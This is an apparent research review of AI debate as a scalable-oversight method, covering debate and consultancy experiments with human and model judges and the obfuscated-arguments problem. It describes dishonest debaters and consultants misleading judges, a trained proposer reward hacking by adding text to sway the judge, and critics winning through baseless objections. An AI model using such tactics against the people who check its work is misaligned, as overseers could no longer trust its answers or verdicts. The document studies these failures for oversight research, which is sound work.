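In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew the passage write one argument for the correct answer to a QuALITY question and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make judges more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) also used QuALITY questions and added a round of counter-arguments. Judges still performed about the same with arguments as without them.

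Michael and colleagues point to three differences between the 2022 experiment and their own 2023 experiment. The 2022 judges could look through the whole passage for 90 seconds, so they may have learned more from skimming than from the debaters. The 2022 debates stopped after at most one rebuttal, whereas in 2023 a debater always had to expect another challenge. The 2022 judges also could not ask questions.

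Later results make the 90 seconds of reading the most likely explanation. Khan and colleagues found that people who could question the debaters were no more accurate than people who read a finished transcript. Their model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which trained debaters on the same dataset, also found that single-turn debates were as useful to judges as two-turn ones. So neither long debates nor questions from the judge seem essential, although the evidence on length comes from AI debaters and mostly from model judges.

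Since that training experiment, researchers' interest has shifted from judges who lack information to judges who lack ability. In 2026, Carro et al. and Elasky et al. each chose not to give their debaters any text hidden from the judge.

### A dispute that ended with one quotation

A debate from the 2023 experiment shows how much one quotation can settle. The debaters argued about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sold small arms to some Cubans. The honest debater argued that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the dishonest debater argued that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

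The judge initially gave the right answer a 50% chance. The dishonest debater had a strong quotation from Pashkov, who says during the sale, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest debater opened with the Cubans' arrest and their complaint that a fat little Russian had framed them. After this round the judge lowered the right answer to 30%, believing that the honest debater's evidence had not mentioned arms. The honest debater pointed out that it had, and the judge admitted the mistake and moved to 60%.

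The judge then asked how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The honest debater quoted the sentence in which Pashkov drops an invoice, taken from the Cubans, on the front seat of a stolen car. It also quoted a later scene in which an officer reports finding the invoice. The judge became 99% confident in the honest debater's answer and ended the debate.

The dispute had moved from Pashkov's motive to whether he framed the Cubans, and then to a sentence that the judge could read. That sentence does not strictly prove why he made the sale, but it is hard to reconcile with the other answer, and the dishonest debater did not contest it. The dishonest debater's quotations were all genuine, but the case was weak because it left something out, and the honest debater knew exactly which passage would show this.

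In a consultancy on the same question, nobody quoted that passage. The consultant defended the wrong answer for eleven turns, quoting the moment when Pashkov pockets the invoice but not the moment when he plants it. The judge suspected that the consultant was hiding something but still ended with 60% confidence in the wrong answer.

### Does any question need a long conjunctive argument?

Most questions in the QuALITY dataset appear to be answerable without the whole story. *L-Eval* (2023), a test of how well language models handle long documents, includes 202 QuALITY questions about 20 stories. It reports that paragraphs extracted from the text were enough to answer most questions in the dataset, so it adds others that require the whole document, such as how many words a story contains.

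Some of the debated questions may still need more than a short quotation to settle them. Pang and colleagues took hurried readers' poor scores as a sign that skimming and simple search are not enough. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that readers had marked as needing more than one or two sentences of context, to avoid those that a single quotation could easily resolve. Khan and colleagues found that, among the debates that judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% and required large inferences or guesses beyond the text in 14%. These are only about 3% and 2% of all debates, but such questions may be more common, because the team did not classify the debates that judges got right.

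"The Cool War" contains a good example. Pashkov and an American colonel each have surgery to look like the other, so a claim about Pashkov's motives depends on which man is acting. In the consultancy, the judge asked for proof that the arms seller was the real Pashkov. The consultant replied that the colonel was in a Stockholm hospital disguised as Pashkov, that Pashkov was ordered to go there, that he flew to Stockholm, and that he met the Cubans before he tried to kidnap the colonel, which is when the two men were first mixed up. The argument is conjunctive because the identification depends on every step, but it has only four steps, and the consultant could support each with a line from the story.

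A claim that something never happens involves many more steps. In one argument that Khan and colleagues print, a debater says the narrator never expresses admiration for a man called Gorb. This has to hold for every sentence in the story, so the claim is a conjunction of hundreds of parts, and a single false part would refute it. But the opponent has the story too, and can search it for one admiring sentence. A similar claim about an archive of several million pages would be much closer to an obfuscated argument, because neither debater could search it all.

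Other inferences across a whole story are less fragile than their length suggests. A reader usually judges a character's attitude from many passages that each add some support, so the conclusion survives if one of them is misleading. Barnes and Christiano never thought that such long but robust arguments were the problem. This dataset can therefore at most support the claim that debate works for short conjunctive arguments and for long ones in which an opponent can find the flaw.

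### How the design compares with the five conditions

Michael and colleagues considered the objection and did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates. They noted some of the differences from the physics debates, which used tricky questions and explicit recursion but did not include quotations or let the judge ask questions.

Both debaters could find the flaw in a dishonest argument, because a story of 28,000 characters takes perhaps 20 or 25 minutes to read and every unhurried reader had already answered the chosen questions correctly. Honest debaters did sometimes miss the decisive passage, which left the judge in much the same position as an obfuscated argument would. But the passage was in the text, and Michael and colleagues expect such mistakes to become rarer as debaters improve. Nobody has a similar reason to expect better debaters to find the flaw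 in an obfuscated argument, because the dishonest debater would also be better at constructing the argument.

The arguments were short enough for the judge to check. Khan and colleagues limited each debater to 450 words. Neither experiment required recursion, so the judge read the whole debate instead of one path through a much larger argument.

Honest and dishonest arguments looked alike, but both were short. No judge had to decide whether to trust a long argument for a true answer, so the experiments could not show what happens to completeness when judges grow suspicious of long arguments. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge in a confusing debate can report low confidence and at least avoid being misled. Doing so would protect soundness but not completeness, and it requires judges to know when they are confused. In the 2023 debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right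 only 88% of the time.

The human participants had some skill at deception. When they acted as consultants and defended a wrong answer, they deceived the judge 40% of the time. But no one had prepared them to use this tactic, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed stronger dishonest strategies. Language models were even less suitable as dishonest debaters. Khan and colleagues report that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and that the team chose tempting distractors partly to reduce this.

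Most importantly, an honest debater could usually prove a suspicion with a quotation. The test without quotations comes closest to removing this advantage, because the dishonest debater can invent a rival version of the story and the honest one can only contradict it. Even then, the honest debater knows which events are invented, whereas the physics debaters could not tell which step was wrong. Michael and colleagues recognize that experts may have knowledge that comes from many examples and cannot be supported with a few passages, and they suggest testing debate on questions that depend on it.

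## Experiments in which the judge sees the whole task but is less able

When the judge sees the whole task, the debaters have no hidden text to quote, so debate has to help by making the reasoning easier to check. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made the first broad comparison of this kind in 2024, on tasks that included mathematics, logic, coding and interpreting images.

Debate still beat consultancy, but Elasky and colleagues note that the gains were smaller than in the experiments with hidden stories. The advantage largely disappeared when Kenton and his co-authors compared debate with the judge answering alone. Carro and colleagues summarize the results as showing that debate offered little benefit over answering directly on tasks with nothing hidden. It could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. Kenton and his co-authors suggested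 that judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for models because developers tune them to answer questions.

More recent results on very hard questions also look poor for debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of expert-level questions and judges weaker than the debaters. Judges were right 49.2% of the time after a standard debate, in which each side had to keep its first answer, and 62.1% of the time when the two models could change their answers and were told to look for the point their disagreement depended on. The second method assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues accept that a dishonest model would threaten it as much as it threatens debate, so the improvement doesn't help with obfuscated arguments.

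### What changes when the consultant chooses the answer

Even a judge who believes everything the consultant says does much better when the consultant chooses which answer to argue for (open consultancy) than when the answer is assigned, because a capable model usually chooses the right one. Some of debate's lead over assigned consultancy may therefore come from the consultant sometimes being made to argue for a wrong answer.

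Fabien Roger argued in a 2024 post, *Open consultancy*, for letting the consultant choose which answer to argue for. An open consultant is closer to a chatbot that answers as well as it can, and debate has to add something to that answer to do better than open consultancy.

But the fairer baseline also leaves out deliberately misleading advisers, so it measures only how a judge copes with an adviser's unintentional mistakes. Obfuscated arguments may never arise in an experiment where every model argues for the answer it would choose itself.

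### A proposer and a critic

Elasky and colleagues let both debaters choose their positions. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic, which is a second copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. They then exchange two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. Both debaters can win, if the solution is right and the critic agreed, and both can lose. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

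The tasks have answers that a program can check. The coding tasks are 976 competitive programming problems from the CodeContests+ dataset, and a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic tasks are the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each shows a few colored grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026; rewritten June 2026), a post by the same team, adds competition mathematics.

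Most of the solutions are right, so a judge could score well by accepting everything. To prevent this, the team uses macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. The F1 score for right solutions is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of right ones it rejects. The F1 score for wrong solutions works the same way with the roles swapped, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60.8% of solutions are right and the judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 60.8% but its macro-F1 is only 37.8%.

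The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage for all eight combinations of models and tasks in the post. The Qwen models come from Alibaba and the gpt-oss models from OpenAI. The numbers in their names are parameter counts in billions.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
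| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
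| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The result for the large Qwen pairing depends partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and to build its own test cases. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the judge did better in consultancy and about the same in debate, so debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. They treat the smaller figure as the safer one. They did not repeat the logic experiments with the simpler prompt.

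Of every 100 programs that the large Qwen model wrote, about 26 were wrong. The judge accepted about 16 of these after consultancy and about 9 after debate. It rejected three or four correct programs in each case. Accepting fewer wrong programs is valuable if the verdicts are to serve as rewards, because rewarding a wrong program teaches a model to write more like it.

### Why debate helped some judges and not others

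Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, measured by macro-F1 with the judge seeing only the solution. In the other two pairings, the critic was slightly behind the judge (gpt-oss) or 0.7 points ahead (small Qwen). All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone does not predict whether debate will help.

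Another experiment fits this explanation. When the team replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the same model that wrote the critiques, debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. When they also used the simpler prompt, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. The lead shrank because the stronger judge needed less help, not because it did worse with debate.

The judges also used the critiques differently. Claude Opus reviewed samples of the transcripts to see whether judges had checked anything themselves before reaching a correct verdict. Judges in the three successful pairings had done so in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. No person verified these ratings, but the drop is too large for small errors to explain.

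In one gpt-oss transcript, for example, the honest critic found a real flaw in a program but lost because the judge made up its check. The problem asks how many points on a grid must be blocked to enclose the center at a given distance n. The critic correctly objected that the program fails when n is zero, where the answer is 1. The judge replied that the program handles this case separately and prints 1, but the program has no such instruction and prints 4.

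The explanation is a promising hypothesis, but it rests on only five pairings. It is also unclear how much checking the successful judges did. In their post, Elasky and colleagues report that the large Qwen judge's recall on code (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. Questions that the critic gets wrong are likely to be harder for the judge too, so the comparison exaggerates how much the judge defers to the critic. But every successful judge scored within three points of its critic, as one would expect if the judges mostly adopted their critics' verdicts.

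### One critique does nearly all the work

Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. On code, simply giving the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own solution, did not bring the judge up to the level reached with debate, and in the small Qwen pairing it made the judge worse.

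Elasky and colleagues limit this conclusion to debates held while a question is being answered. Rebuttals might still help in training, for example by giving debaters more ways of arguing to try out. For labeling a single answer, though, the researchers suggest asking for one critique and then a verdict, which takes less computation.

A commenter on the team's post objected that this is hardly debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader." He thought scalable oversight should test the adversarial case. The team agreed that its format is cooperative and said it wanted to test both cooperative and adversarial formats under training.

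The same commenter worried that macro-F1 favors debate, because judges agree with almost everything in consultancy and macro-F1 penalizes lopsided guessing. The authors calculated that random judges with the same rates of agreement would differ by only about one point on the large Qwen code task, far less than the gap they found. Debate also raised plain accuracy over consultancy in the successful pairings, though by smaller margins of 10.8 and 10.9 points on logic and 7.6 points on code.

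### Mathematics gives a weaker result

The post counts two of the three mathematics pairings as successes, because debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points for the large Qwen models and 6.4 points for gpt-oss. But consultancy is a poor baseline here, because in all three pairings the judge did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution than after seeing the solution alone. The team read the transcripts and found that the defense led judges to agree with wrong answers.

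Compared with giving the judge only the solution, debate gained 4.9 points for the large Qwen pairing, lost 0.4 for gpt-oss, and lost 5.0 for the small Qwen pairing, which the post counts as a failure. The gpt-oss debate therefore protected the judge from a bad adviser but gave it no information it could not have worked out unaided. Kenton and his co-authors found the same pattern in 2024.

The team's reason for leaving mathematics out of its paper is a second reason for caution. Mathematics problems are marked on the final number, which can be right even if nobody has checked the argument behind it. In one pilot debate, the proposer had to find the largest possible value of a ratio. It asserted that a sequence falling in equal steps gives the maximum, and calculated the answer from that. The critic accepted the assertion and checked only the arithmetic. The number was right, so the records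 show a good solution and a good critique, although the proposer gave no support for the assertion on which the answer depended.

In another pilot, the proposer misread a problem about handing out candy and arrived at the wrong answer, 300. The critic called the derivation "logically sound" and agreed. Both critics checked what was easy to check and skipped the step that mattered.

### People judging unfamiliar claims

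The judges in those experiments were all models, but Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people across five experiments to judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, and the experimenters assigned the positions.

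In one pair of statements about American policy in the 1970s, the true one is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government funded exploratory research and gave up because supersonic travel was not viable. The honest debater points out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The dishonest debater replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

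Of the 92 people who read a debate, 41.3% answered correctly beforehand and 57.6% afterward. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. The probability of such a lopsided result by chance is 2.8% after correction for the number of tests. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

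These figures show that people improved after a debate. They are weaker evidence that debate is better than consultancy, because a significant change in one group but not the other does not establish that the groups differ. Carro and colleagues describe tests for comparing formats, but for single human judges, their main text reports only a comparison between two versions of debate.

A rough calculation from their figures gives mixed support. A gap as large as the one between the final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, would appear by chance about one time in four. The changes in score differ by 18.8 points, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time before any correction for multiple tests. But the debate group started ten points lower and had more mistakes to correct, so part of that difference may be due to who happened to be in each group.

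The final accuracy of 57.6% is also low. Guessing between the two statements would give 50%, which is within the margin of error (about 47% to 67%). Judges who started with a false belief about the general topic improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but were still wrong more often than right. In two other groups, 232 people read a debate before discussing it with others, and including them gives a steadier estimate. Across all 324 readers, debate raised accuracy from about 48% to 59% before any discussion, which is still far from reliable.

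### Model judges and prior beliefs

The same debates helped model judges less. Among five commercial models judging without special instructions, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was just short of statistical significance, and the other three barely changed. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Sonnet 4 also lost accuracy in consultancy, and its final scores in debate and consultancy did not differ significantly.

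Carro and colleagues think that the commercial models already knew most of the facts from their training data, so they had little to learn from a debate. To create judges who started out wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate helped some of these judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 50.3% to 60.1% across judges with true and false beliefs, but Sonnet 4 moved further towards whatever belief it had been given. It is unclear what this shows about persuasion, because the instructions asked the model both to keep to its assigned view and to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough.

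Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had already studied judges' prior beliefs in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They grouped human and model judges by whether their views were mainstream or skeptical, and had them judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Carro and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy in that study, with smaller gains for people than in their own experiment. Both studies test whether a good argument can overcome a judge's bias, but the 2020 objection arises even with an unbiased judge.

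### Where the flaws lay

If one critique provides nearly all of the benefit of debate, the flaws that debate exposed must have been easy for the critic to find. A model as able as the proposer found them in a single reading, without having to follow a dispute through several levels. The flaw in an obfuscated argument is supposed to be one that such a model can't find this way.

In a typical debate, the judge assesses a program that has to construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program accepted any total from n upwards. Without a debate, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum, and the judge worked through a tree with three nodes and saw the program fail.

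A critic of a program also doesn't need to know where the flaw is. Unlike Barnes with her water pipes, the critic can show that the program is wrong with one input that gives the wrong output. Similarly, in a logic puzzle, one example that doesn't fit the proposed rule is enough to reject it. The honest side can therefore justify its suspicion to any judge who is willing to check, so the fourth of the five conditions is not met.

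Programs could in principle provide the missing case. A program is correct only if it works on every permitted input, and if it fails on just one in a billion, neither the proposer nor the critic may ever find the error. But unless one of the hidden tests triggers that error, the experimenters will record the program as correct. An experiment that uses a short list of tests to decide which programs are correct will therefore mostly contain flaws that such a list can catch. The tree-building program, for example, failed six of its ten tests.

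The cases closest to the objection are those in which the critic missed the flaw. Based on the published counts, critics endorsed about 22% of the wrong solutions in the Gemini pairing, 27% for the large Qwen models, 37% for the small ones, 51% for Opus and 53% for gpt-oss. In those cases neither debater located or even suspected an error, whereas an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument would suspect one. In the transcripts that Claude Opus reviewed, critics who reached a correct verdict had worked it out for themselves and shown their reasoning at least 95% of the time, so correct suspicions without supporting reasoning seem to have been rare.

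In the Opus result, macro-F1 rose even though the judge did not catch more wrong answers. Compared with seeing only the solution, seeing one critique as well cut the share of puzzles on which the judge rejected a right answer from 21.0% to 0.8%, while the share on which it accepted a wrong answer rose slightly, from 16.0% to 19.2%. The critic mostly helped by assuring the judge that good solutions were correct. This is useful for completeness, but a judge who learns to trust such assurances has no defense against a debater who gives them falsely.

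The arguments were also small. A judge could read the whole program or grid, and no experiment split a claim into subclaims and left most of them unread. The mathematics problems come closest to meeting the second and third conditions, because honest proofs can be long and depend on every step. But these proofs were short enough for the judge to read in full, and only the final number was marked, so the results don't show whether anyone checked the proofs.

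The debates between Claude Opus 4.5 and itself differ in that the judge could not look up whether Concorde had flown, so the honest debater could only assert the answer. An able liar might exploit this, and people who judge by how convincing each side sounds would have little basis for choosing between them. But the honest debater still knows which statement is false and can say so in a sentence, and at 300 words a side the arguments were too short to hide a flaw.

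Elasky and colleagues say that the obfuscated-arguments concern does not directly apply to their protocol, because the analysis by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras assumes a different debate structure and specific computational limits. Their conclusion seems right, but for a simpler reason. Barnes and Christiano found the problem in ordinary debates between people, and it could also appear in debates about code or mathematics. It did not appear in Elasky and colleagues' experiment because the proposer and critic both argued for what they believed, so neither had a reason to create it. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment did have to defend false claims, but only because they were told to, and they had no chance to learn which tricks worked. The team accepts that its results describe the average case and say little about the worst one. A debater rewarded each time it fooled the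 judge would have a reason to look for the worst case.

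## Experiments that train or optimise debaters to win

A model that is only prompted to debate has little incentive to try an obfuscated argument. Training creates that incentive by making winning speeches more likely in later debates, whatever made them win. A debater that happened to produce a long argument whose flaw nobody could find would be rewarded and learn to write more like it. Training is therefore the most natural way to meet the fifth condition, a debater able to use the strategy.

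### Early training on hidden stories

Ansh Radhakrishnan described some of the first training runs in a 2023 progress update from Anthropic. Versions of the company's Claude 2 model argued over QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Each debater wrote one statement without seeing the other's, because in earlier attempts the models had failed to engage with their opponents. A debater's reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred its answer.

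The debaters became better at winning. When Radhakrishnan also trained the judge to predict the right answer, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. This improvement probably came from training the judge, because a given judge was not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time were not capable enough for stronger debaters to help.

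To allow for obfuscated arguments, Anthropic's research plan let a debate end undecided if neither side made a complete, convincing case. This rule makes the judge harder to fool, but an honest debater still cannot establish a true answer that needs a long argument. The training runs did not test the rule, because the judge always had to pick an answer.

A year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael found a clearer benefit from training. Their debater was a small open model, Llama 3 8B, and their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they tuned on human verdicts. At each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each and trained the debater to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

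On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate existing transcripts. Training a consultant to persuade the judge did not produce a similar gain. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The trained consultant seems to have quoted less, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first.

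Rebuttals contributed little to this result. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading speeches by two consultants who had argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's. The debaters therefore helped mainly by presenting better evidence for each side. An obfuscated argument is dangerous because the opponent cannot refute it, so an experiment in which refutation hardly mattered provides little evidence about that danger. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might learn to confuse the judge with such arguments.

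### Training a proposer and a critic on mathematics

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained debaters in 2026 on problems that the judge could read in full. The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. One model learned to write solutions as Alice and criticize them as Bob. The model was slightly worse at the problems than the judge at first, but soon became better.

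The study compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. In the baseline, the judge read her solution without a critique. In the other, a program compared her final answer with the known answer, which gives a rough upper limit on performance. The debate runs used known answers only to measure progress.

| What determined Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
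| The judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| The judge after Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| The known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and the upper limit, or about 45%. The gain is small in absolute terms, and Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after accuracy peaked more important. With the judge alone, Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising, but with debate her accuracy stayed close to its peak. When a task has no known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer.

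Reward hacking is the general name for earning a high reward without doing the task well. Kenton and colleagues measured it by the decline of the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. If 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones, its MCC is 0.58. If Alice then learns to make the judge accept 20 wrong answers instead of 10, her wins rise from 80 to 90, but the MCC falls to 0.19.

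Something similar happened in the baseline, where Alice learned to add text meant to influence the judge. One such habit appeared in about 90% of her solutions within the first third of training. The judge's visible reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, Alice still took shortcuts but did not develop the same habits, and the judge's MCC held steady for much longer.

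The comparison has some weaknesses. To keep debate training stable, the team made each model update four times smaller, and only about half of the data trained Alice's solutions. The three baseline runs differ only in random seed, so slower learning, rather than Bob, could explain part of the delay in reward hacking. The 45% figure also depends on a single run with known answers. Kenton and colleagues report a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

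Another test weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, which made it depend more on the debaters. Adding Bob's critique kept the judge reliable for longer, and letting Alice reply to Bob helped further. With both, Alice became almost as accurate as in a debate before the normal judge, which had gained nothing from her reply.

They also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but training brought her accuracy back to about the usual peak, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. This result is encouraging for debate on problems that the model can solve. But because Alice stopped being dishonest during training, the experiment did not show what a skilled dishonest debater would have done on a problem where the truth was harder to find.

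### What the critic learned

Bob's reward is the share of the judge's votes that Alice doesn't win, so he gains from attacking her even when she is right. By contrast, Irving and colleagues saw it as an advantage of the 2018 proposal that nobody would be rewarded for fooling the judge.

In a post about their paper, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob's intended role to a highly motivated defense attorney's, arguing the case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, they discard Bob and keep only Alice's first response. They therefore accept that Bob may lie, as long as Alice learns to give correct answers.

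In early experiments, this freedom gave Bob too much of an advantage. He wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The team then capped his critiques at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced his reward when he exceeded the cap. This kept the judge reliable and Alice accurate. Bob found some real gaps in her solutions, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems and relied on emphatic language. In most runs the team instructed him to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training he rarely conceded.

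The word limit can make subtle errors harder to explain, which bears directly on obfuscated arguments. A critic can point out a wrong line of arithmetic in 50 words, but may need several pages to explain a subtle error in a long proof. Kenton and colleagues warn that the limit could make the judge miss such errors. A protocol that depends on short critiques has not been shown to handle the disputes for which Irving and colleagues designed recursion.

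In another 2026 experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-30B debaters on competition mathematics, with a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, and with this judge the debate versions did better than training without a critic. But in the version with the most turns, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to make harsh, unfounded objections in its final speech. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, this problem appeared later and was milder.

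These results come from one random seed. Kenton and colleagues add that the debaters could already solve most of the problems before training, and they think this is why the researchers limited how long the models could reason.

The solutions were able to improve while the verdicts got worse because the training algorithm compares several solutions to the same problem, so it needs only a difference in how often right and wrong ones win. Training can therefore work even when the judge is too suspicious of all solutions. For example, a judge that accepts 15% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones fails completeness badly, but right solutions still win three times as often.

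Obfuscated arguments could remove even that difference. If a long argument for a wrong answer looks the same to everyone as a long argument for a right one, the judge will accept both equally often, and the proposer can learn nothing from the verdicts. A critic who objects loudly to every solution does less harm, as long as the judge still finds the objections slightly more convincing when the solution is wrong.

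### Selecting winning arguments without training

Training runs are expensive and hard to keep stable, so Gould and co-authors at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried a cheaper substitute. They generated many arguments and favored the ones the judge scored highest, a method known as best-of-n. This approximates what training would reinforce, without changing the model.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, where the debate included a rebuttal, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was right after reading each exchange. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if each side drew n arguments at random and used its best one. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of N, the chance that best-of-n selects it is

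P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws ranks above r, and the second is the chance that they all rank below it. In a pool of 50, the top solution has a 2% chance of selection with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. The critic's ranking is reversed, with the critique that lowers the judge's estimate the most at the top. The calculation starts with the last speaker and works back to the proposer, who then favors the solutions that hold up best against critiques.

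The main experiment covered 28 questions: programming problems, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Without a critic, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the chosen programs less likely to be correct, even though the judge rated them higher. On the grid puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced the harm where selection had favored mistakes. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on programs and puzzles but made them worse in Lean.

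On programs and puzzles, debate also did better than letting the proposer write a similar amount of extra reasoning, but in Lean the extra reasoning helped more.

Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no difference compared with using ordinary ones. This would be a serious problem for debate if it held in general, since the theory relies on each side getting better at exposing the other. But the researchers call their evidence inconclusive, because their estimates became noisier as they selected more strongly, and a proposer under more pressure might have learned to get past the ordinary critic.

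In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues trained Alice against a critic that did not learn, and she did no better than without a critic. They concluded that training both players together was essential. The two findings are compatible because a fixed critic and a fixed judge together form a fixed source of reward, and Alice can learn its weaknesses over thousands of updates. Choosing the best of ten solutions gives her much less opportunity to do so.

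Best-of-n is also poorly suited to finding rare tactics. If a model writes an obfuscated argument once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 28 questions with 50 solutions each would have a 13% chance of containing at least one. A training run with 50,000 debates would contain about five, and if those five won, training would make the tactic more common. Training therefore also requires the model to produce something close to the tactic first.

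### Judge hacking and obfuscation

Most of the failures in these experiments are judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's weaknesses rather than on the merits. The Qwen critic is a clear example, because it condemned correct solutions with baseless objections that a more careful judge would have dismissed.

In Barnes's question about the two water pipes, a more attentive judge would not have solved the problem of obfuscation, because the honest debater could not say which step of the argument was wrong.

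*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical paper, separated the two problems before the 2020 report. The first is that a debater may exploit a "bug" in the human judge. The second is that a losing debater may complicate the debate on purpose to make the outcome less predictable.

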